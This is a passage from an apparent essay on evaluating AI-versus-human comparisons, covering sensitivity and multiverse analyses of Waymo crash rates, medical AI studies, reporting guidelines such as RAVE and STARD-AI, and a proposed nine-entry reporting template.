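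Waymo's ratio of 3.2 gives an E-value of about 5.8. This means a driving condition could explain the whole gap if it made crashes about 5.8 times as likely and were about 5.8 times as common in human driving as in Waymo's. If one of those numbers were lower, the other would have to be higher. But a condition that only doubles the risk of a crash can't explain a threefold gap, however much more common it is in human driving. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used similar reasoning in 1959 to argue that no hidden factor was likely to account for the whole link between smoking and lung cancer.

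VanderWeele and Ding recommend also calculating the E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. For Waymo, that E-value is about 4.4. VanderWeele and Ding warn that the E-value doesn't cover measurement errors. It therefore can't be used to decide which collisions count as crashes, the choice that reverses Waymo's result.

### Running every defensible combination

A tipping-point analysis usually changes one assumption at a time, while a *multiverse analysis* calculates the result for every combination of defensible choices. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) introduced the method and applied it to a psychology study. That study claimed that women's fertility was linked to their religious and political attitudes, but in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships.

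Steegen et al. took most of their alternatives from the original researchers' other papers. They used five ways to define the fertile days, two ways to estimate the next period, three ways to decide who was single, three rules on excluding women by cycle length, and two on excluding women who were unsure of their dates. These gave 180 combinations for the first of the study's two experiments, and Steegen et al. analysed the 120 that did not contradict themselves. The published effect on religiosity was statistically significant, but only seven of the 120 combinations gave a significant result.

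In the second experiment, about half of the 210 combinations gave a significant effect for most of the outcomes. Much of the disagreement came from one badly worded answer option, "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe a single woman or one in a relationship. A clearer question would have cut the number of combinations to 70. A multiverse analysis can therefore show researchers which measurements to improve.

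The same method works for Waymo's crash rate. The table combines three ways of counting Waymo's crashes with two human baselines. The "All human crashes" baseline assumes that half of crashes go unreported. In each cell, the first figure uses human drivers' mix of cities and the second uses Waymo's.

| Waymo crashes counted | Against reported human crashes | Against all human crashes |
|---|---|---|
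| The 25 clearly police-reportable | 88% or 87% lower | 94% or 93% lower |
| Those and the 39 doubtful ones | 68% or 67% lower | 84% or 83% lower |
| All 372 reports | 83% or 94% higher | 8% or 3% lower |

Waymo is ahead in ten of the 12 combinations, but six of the 12 are inconsistent. Four are unfair to people because they compare only the Waymo crashes that a person would have reported with all human crashes, reported or not. The other two compare every Waymo report with only the crashes people reported, which is unfair to Waymo. Waymo leads in all six consistent combinations, by 3% to 88%. The 3% and 8% leads would disappear if 45% of human crashes went unreported instead of 50%.

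### Can bad combinations manufacture doubt?

A critic who dislikes a result could add weak analysis options until some combination reverses it. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, show how quickly this can hide a sound result. Five choices with two options each produce 32 combinations. If one option is clearly better for each choice, only one combination, or 3%, is justified. With three options per choice, the share falls to 0.4%. Readers may be impressed by the number of analyses and conclude that the evidence is too mixed to settle the question.

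*What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, by Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, describes a real example, a large multiverse analysis in political science that reported very unstable results. When Katrin Auspurg reanalysed it in 2025 with one clearly defined question, many of the models were no longer justified, and those models had produced much of the instability.

Del Giudice and Gangestad would include all the options in a multiverse analysis only when there is good reason to think they are equivalent. When one option is better, analysts should use it, and when nobody knows, they should treat the analysis as exploratory. Each multiverse should also address a single question, but the consistent combinations in the Waymo table address two. Waymo's rate is 67% to 88% lower than the human rate for crashes serious enough to report, but the records don't show whether Waymo or human drivers have the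 lower rate for collisions of any size.

Counting how many combinations favour the AI is a mistake, even when all of them are defensible. If 90% do, that doesn't mean the AI has a 90% chance of being better, because anyone can raise the percentage by adding near-copies of a favourable option. A reader should instead identify which choice causes the reversals and decide whether that choice makes sense.

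Judging which options are defensible still leaves room for bias. Rohrer and colleagues warn that researchers may call two options equivalent because both support their conclusion. They also mention two teams who ran such analyses on the same data about teenagers' technology use and disagreed about whether the harm was substantial. Choosing the options before seeing the results would help, but it wouldn't resolve an honest disagreement.

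I think the objection is a good reason to distrust a multiverse analysis that doesn't justify its options, but not to go back to reporting one combination. Steegen et al. accept that their lists are subjective and argue that a single result, presented as if no other were possible, misleads readers more. Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, a recent guide to the method, note that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis. If the list is published, critics at least have to say which option they reject.

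### Reporting bounds

When nobody can name a best value for an unknown quantity but everyone can agree on its limits, the evaluator can report the lowest and highest results those limits allow. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, and Linden, Mathur and VanderWeele (2020) list a 1990 paper of his among the sources of modern sensitivity analysis.

Suppose doctors receive 100 cases, get 48 right and 32 wrong, and run out of time for the other 20. With enough time, they would have scored between 48%, if they got all 20 wrong, and 68%, if they got them all right. An AI system that scores 75% is ahead in either case, but one that scores 65% may not be. If the evaluator assumes that the doctors would have been no more accurate on the unfinished cases than on the 80 they finished, the upper bound falls to 60%, and the 65% system is ahead too. Stronger assumptions narrow the bounds,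 but the conclusion may be wrong if the assumptions are.

Bounds are also useful for rare events. Waymo's record of no fatal crashes in 50 million miles is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.06 fatal crashes per million miles, almost three times the human rate.

Even a crash-free record by July 2026 would have been weak evidence that Tesla's robotaxis without a human supervisor were safer than human drivers. Electrek reported that they had driven only 380,000 miles. At the Austin rate, average human drivers would have about 1.3 police-reported crashes over that distance, and roughly a quarter of the time they would have none.

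### Which results reverse

Waymo appears in all three groups because an AI system's group depends on the choice being tested.

| Group | Comparison | Choice or missing evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | AI agents and experts on RE-Bench | Two hours or eight | Agents score four times as high, or experts are narrowly ahead |
| Reversed | Waymo and people, all crashes | Police-reportable crashes or every Waymo report | Waymo's rate is 68% lower, or 83% higher |
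| Reversed | MAI-DxO and doctors with references, cost of tests | Per case or per correct diagnosis | AI costs 15% more, or half as much |
| Reversed | Google's AI and the first reader of English mammograms | A missed cancer is worse than about five false alarms, or not | AI is better, or the radiologist is |
| Reversed | GPT-5.5 and gold medallists on a 2022 olympiad problem | Average or best wording of the prompt | AI is 10 points behind, or 2 ahead |
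| Reversed | Machine and human translation, 2018 | Single sentences or whole articles | Slight preference for the machine, within chance, or a significant one for people |
| Size only | MAI-DxO and doctors on journal cases | Without or with references | AI leads by 61 points, or 47 |
| Size only | MAI-DxO and doctors | Journal cases or emergency cases | AI leads by 47 points, or 33 |
| Size only | o1 and the better of two physicians on emergency records | At triage or at admission | AI leads by 12 points, or by 3, which is within chance |
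| Size only | Waymo and people, injury crashes | With or without the underreporting correction | Waymo's rate is 82% lower, or 74% |
| Size only | Waymo and people, injury insurance claims | All vehicles or the newest ones | Waymo has 92% fewer, or 90% |
| Size only | Tesla's FSD and manual driving | Average American driver or other Teslas with active safety | Over seven times fewer major collisions, or just over two |
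| Undetermined | Waymo and people in Austin | Only two Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate is about 4% higher |
| Undetermined | Waymo and people, fatal crashes | Too few miles | No Waymo deaths, about one expected for people |
| Undetermined | Cruise and Zoox, and people | No published mileage | No crash rate |
| Undetermined | Tesla's Autopilot and manual driving | Uncertain adjustment for road type | 43% fewer crashes before it, 10% after |
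| Undetermined | GPT-4 and new lawyers on the bar exam | Estimated spread of scores | Roughly a tie |
| Undetermined | Gemini 3.0 Pro and radiology trainees | Published or recalculated human score | AI is 6 points ahead, or 5 behind |
| Undetermined | MedGemma and radiology trainees on ReXVQA | Wording gives away many answers | AI leads by 13 points |
| Undetermined | AI and programmers on SWE-bench Verified | No independent human score | Human patches pass by design |
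| Undetermined | Doctors with and without GPT-4 in Goh's trial | Wide confidence interval | 2 points better with AI, from 4 worse to 8 better |
| Undetermined | Breast screening with and without AI, interval cancers | Wide confidence interval | 12% fewer with AI, from 35% fewer to 18% more |

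## How evaluators should report a comparison

Some comparisons stay undetermined only because someone left out a number, such as Cruise's mileage. Guidelines in AI testing, driving safety and medicine already list much of what a study should disclose.

### Human baselines in AI tests

Wei and colleagues reviewed their 115 baselines with a checklist based on research on measurement and AI evaluation. It covers how to design, run and report a baseline. Besides the poor documentation, they found that existing methods weren't rigorous enough to measure differences between AI and people reliably. Their data are public, so others can check their work.

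In a narrower audit, *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 papers that introduced tests of questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline. Among the other 49, 28 didn't say how many people took part, only one gave a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. The researchers may have run these studies carefully, as Kang and colleagues point out, but readers can't tell.

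Kang and colleagues then measured how much such details matter. They took 960 questions from ten tests, reduced each to two possible answers, and varied how long people saw the image and when they first saw the question.

| Image shown for | Question first shown | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 68.7% |
| As long as the person wanted | After the image | 75.8% |
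| As long as the person wanted | Before the image | 81.0% |

Thirteen of 20 AI models outscored people under the hardest conditions, but only six did under the easiest, so the result reversed for seven models. Few evaluators would show people an image for only 80 milliseconds, so the range in ordinary testing is narrower. The 5-point gap between the two conditions without a time limit is more realistic, and a paper could easily fail to mention which of those two conditions it used.

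Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first and giving them unlimited time, because this is closest to how models take the test. These conditions can still be unfair. On V\*, a test of small details in large images, people scored 60.6%, compared with the 98.95% reported in the test's original paper. The images were displayed at a fixed size, so some details may have been too small to see. Kang and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to let people zoom in, or else to say that the display limited the human score.

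AI companies usually publish their own test results in a report released with a new model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for these reports, beginning with tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. A company that uses a human baseline should describe who the people were, how it recruited them, how they scored, what time and resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. A company without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

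Differences between the two tests can be easy to overlook. For example, OpenAI made a multiple-choice biology test open-ended so that it would be harder and more realistic. A human score from the multiple-choice version would be too high to serve as a baseline. In Kang's study, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points when questions that had been cut to two answer options were given back their original two to five.

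### Advice from government institutes

The AAIMES Network includes some government institutes that test AI systems. Its document *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian government, advises evaluators to disclose the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty, and any ties to the developer.

If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. The human score also needs an interval, which should account for the choice of people as well as questions.

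When an AI system and a human answer the same questions, evaluators should report an interval for the difference between their scores, because their separate intervals can overlap even when there is strong evidence that one is better. Suppose a doctor gets 83 of 100 questions right and an AI system gets the same 83 right plus eight more. Their intervals overlap, but if the two were equally good, all eight differences would favor the same side less than 1% of the time.

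### The RAVE checklist for driving studies

Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *RAVE checklist*, made 15 recommendations for studies that compare the crash records of driverless cars and people. The authors work for universities, insurers, research bodies and companies, including Waymo and Cruise. They split the recommendations into 43 specific items and labelled 28 of them "required". These items have the most to do with units:

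| Item | What researchers should do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Deal with differences in how companies and drivers report crashes | Required |
| 1b | Deal with differences in driving conditions, such as road type | Recommended |
| 1c | Use the same units for crashes and exposure on both sides | Required |
| 4a | Document and justify any conversion, such as an underreporting correction | Required |
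| 14b | Discuss the limits of using minor crashes to judge serious ones | Required |
| 15a | Give crashes per mile instead of miles per crash | Recommended |

Item 1c rules out comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles with a country's crashes. Waymo explains a different problem with counting injured people. Suppose a robotaxi drives 100 miles and then collides with a human-driven car, injuring two people. The fleet's rate is two injured people per 100 miles. If the other car is also from the fleet and has also driven 100 miles, the rate halves to two injured people per 200 miles, although each robotaxi still crashes once every 100 miles. A growing fleet could therefore appear to become safer just because more of its crashes are between its own cars.

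RAVE only recommends item 1b, which is odd because road type accounted for most of Autopilot's advertised advantage. Data on human driving are often too poor for a full adjustment, but RAVE's required items already apply only where the data allow, so RAVE could require 1b on the same terms.

RAVE also tells researchers who can't remove a bias to favour conservative choices, which underestimate the driverless car's safety. This protects the public from a company's optimism. But a city that bans a safer car because of a deliberately low estimate also puts people at risk, so researchers should publish their best estimate next to the conservative one.

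### Why miles per crash can mislead

Scanlon and colleagues illustrate item 15a with two driverless systems. Each goes 250,000 miles further between crashes than the human drivers in its comparison.

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Human miles per crash | 750,000 | 250,000 |
| Driverless miles per crash | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Human crashes per million miles | 1.33 | 4 |
| Driverless crashes per million miles | 1 | 2 |
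| Reduction in crashes | 25% | 50% |

Over 10 million miles, the first system would avoid about three crashes and the second would avoid 20. The same gain in miles per crash prevents more crashes when crashes are frequent.

Tesla publishes miles per collision, which can mislead readers comparing improvements. Teslas with active safety features go about 1.3 million miles further between major collisions than Teslas without them. Those using Full Self-Driving go another 2.9 million miles, which looks like more than twice the improvement. But the first step corresponds to 0.72 fewer collisions per million miles and the second to about 0.26, so changing the unit reverses which step looks bigger. Differences between drivers and roads may explain part of both steps.

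### The planned international standard

RAVE also helped prompt work on an international standard, according to Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. The project began on 28 January 2026, according to *Road vehicles*, a page from the German standards body DIN. ISO's *Road vehicles — Retrospective safety performance assessment for Automated Driving Systems* lists it as a working draft, an early stage. The document will recommend practices for studying crashes after driverless cars are on the road and will leave out simulations and near misses.

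The paper on scientific consensus, whose authors all work for Waymo, also recommends that researchers publish the human benchmark before a fleet has driven far and choose the study period before they analyse the data. Otherwise a company could try many outcomes and dates and report the most flattering combination.

### Medical guidelines and the people in a study

Medicine has different guidelines for different kinds of study. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* lists STARD-AI for diagnostic accuracy, CONSORT-AI for clinical trials, DECIDE-AI for early use with patients and TRIPOD+AI for models that predict a patient's risk.

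STARD-AI is the reporting guideline that most closely fits a test of AI against doctors. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends a general guideline from 2015. It adds or changes 18 items, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*. The AI items emphasize where the data came from, who labelled them, and whether anyone tested the system on outside data, according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*.

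Under CONSORT-AI, trial reports should state whether people handled the AI's input and what expertise this required, and should describe users' training. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* gives the example of a doctor who selects clips from a colonoscopy video for an AI system that looks for polyps. If only an experienced doctor can choose good clips, the system may do worse in a clinic without one. According to *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, researchers following DECIDE-AI should describe the intended users and how the system fits into patients' care.

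Such details can change how readers interpret a result. Without knowing that most of the doctors in Goh's trial rarely or never used chatbots, a reader might assume that its result also applied to experienced users.

Studies that compare AI with doctors also need to describe the doctors. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making* reviewed 56 studies of AI in cancer care, 40 of which compared the AI with clinicians. The number of clinicians per model averaged 12 but ranged from 1 to 109. When a study tests only one clinician, readers can't tell how much the result reflects that person's skill rather than the profession's.

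### What the three fields require

All three fields require evaluators to state their question, describe their data and methods, and report uncertainty. Each also has a requirement that the others could adopt.

- Driving safety requires matching units of exposure. A diagnosis study that followed this rule would say whether it counts costs per case or per correct diagnosis.
- Medicine asks about the skill and training of the people who use the AI. This would also help in studies of programmers, whose speed depends heavily on how well they know the code.
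- In AI testing, McCaslin and colleagues ask companies to say what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they decided this in advance. They also explain what to do when some details are too dangerous to publish.

### A short reporting template

These nine entries combine the most useful requirements and would fit on one page.

| Entry | What to report |
|---|---|
| Question | Whether the claim is about capability, replacement or assistance |
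| Conditions | Each side's time, tools, information, attempts and cost, with the exact model and scaffold |
| Task source | Where the tasks came from, who chose them and whether the AI could have seen them |
| Success rule | What counted as success, who judged it and whether they knew which side they were judging |
| Reference population | Who the people were, how many took part, how they were chosen and how much their scores varied |
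| Exposure | The number of cases, hours or miles on each side, in the same unit |
| Errors by type | Misses and false alarms, or crashes by severity |
| Uncertainty | An interval for the difference between the two sides |
| Reversals | Any defensible choice that would put the other side ahead |

A headline has room for only a few of these, but the sentence below it can hold several more. Revell's article had the headline *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*. A more informative version would be:

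> Microsoft's AI diagnoses 83% of difficult written cases, while generalist doctors with reference works diagnose 36%
>
> The doctors couldn't consult colleagues, and neither side examined a patient. The AI's lead was smaller on more typical emergency cases, where it diagnosed 80% and the doctors diagnosed 47%.

Unlike the original, this headline gives both scores and says what the doctors could look up.

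IIHS announced its driving study as *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. It could have written:

> Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile serious enough to report to police than human drivers in four cities, excluding freeways. The rates were 1.28 and 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's cars hadn't driven far enough for a comparison of deaths.

The original headline doesn't define "crash", even though changing the definition can reverse the result. An editor who needs a shorter headline should cut the percentage before cutting "serious enough to report".

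### Human baselines are expensive

The cost of a human baseline depends mostly on who takes the test. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers paid 424 online participants £15 an hour for an average of 53 minutes. That comes to about £5,700 before fees, or 74p per answer. For *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biology skills, researchers paid experts $200 for each finished task, around 200 times as much per answer.

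The cheaper baseline also measured something different, because its participants could use the internet and AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. The biologists could not use AI at all, and the researchers checked screenshots to enforce the ban. A baseline like the cheaper one is not suitable for a claim about experts or unaided people, even if it costs less.

Evaluators can save money by giving people a random sample of the tasks. If three experts each attempted 1,000 tasks at $200 a task, the baseline would cost $600,000. Having them each attempt 100 randomly chosen tasks instead would cost $60,000 and estimate their average score on all 1,000 to within about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to confirm a lead as large as Microsoft's 47 points, but not a 3-point lead.

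Cost also doesn't justify poor documentation. A researcher who has already paid for a human baseline can report the time limit and the number of participants at no extra cost. A company that can't afford a baseline can still publish its model's score, as long as it doesn't claim that the model beats people.

### Models are out of date by publication

Medical journals can take many months to publish a study, and AI companies may release several models in that time, but the human scores remain useful. Datta and colleagues could compare Gemini 3.0 Pro with radiology trainees three months after their first tests because they already had the trainees' results. Evaluators who keep their tasks and scoring rules can compare each new model with the same human scores.

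Human scores eventually become outdated too, especially if people start using AI in their normal work. By then, a model may have trained on the test answers. Reports should therefore date both the human and AI results and name the exact model.

Some old results are more out of date than others. If an AI system clearly beat doctors in a sound test two years ago, current systems probably would too, but a loss from that time is weak evidence about how current systems would do.

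Driving studies face a harder version of this problem, because crashes take time to accumulate while the software changes. Studying only the latest version gives a more current result, but with fewer miles and a wider interval. Combining several years narrows the interval but mixes in results from older software. The best choice depends on whether the question is about the present car or the fleet's record, which is another reason to settle the question first.

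### Disclosure can reveal the answers

Once a test is public, developers may train models on its questions, and its scores then no longer show how well a model handles new problems. Detailed results from a test of biological weapons knowledge could also help someone build a weapon.

None of the nine entries in the template requires evaluators to publish the questions. An evaluator can say that 20 physicians had an hour for ten unpublished cases without revealing the cases. AAIMES Network suggests releasing part of a test and keeping the rest secret. If a model scores 90% on the public part and 70% on the secret part, it may have seen the public answers. Human scores strengthen this check because, if people do equally well on both parts, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the model's drop.

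But secrecy can also hide mistakes. Asadi and colleagues showed that a model could answer many chest X-ray questions without the X-rays, and they needed the questions to discover this. For sensitive material, McCaslin and colleagues offer the good compromise of giving the details to an independent body and publishing its statement about them. That body should be free to look for flaws in the test as well as confirm that the company ran it.

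### Do checklists change what researchers report?

McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022) say in *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts* that evidence suggests reporting guidelines can make reports more complete, especially when researchers know about them. Bossuyt helped write the STARD-AI guideline, so he isn't a neutral judge. Journals that adopt a checklist may also have been more careful to begin with, which would make the checklist look more effective than it is.

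Checklists don't work well if people can't agree on whether a paper has followed them. *AID-RT* describes a study in which six researchers used two medical checklists to score ten papers on AI in radiotherapy. They agreed no more often than chance would predict. A checklist's length can also be a barrier, and *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* names it as a weakness of STARD-AI.

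There is less evidence about AI companies' reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard and found noticeable differences. Those reports came out before the standard, so they can't show whether it works. Repeating the comparison with newer reports would show whether disclosure has improved, though any improvement might have other causes.

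The simplest entries are probably the most likely to change practice. Two reviewers can easily agree on whether a paper states how many people took part and how long they had, but may never agree on whether it "minimized bias". A journal could refuse to publish a claim of superhuman performance until the simple entries are complete, and leave its expert reviewers to judge whether the comparison was fair.
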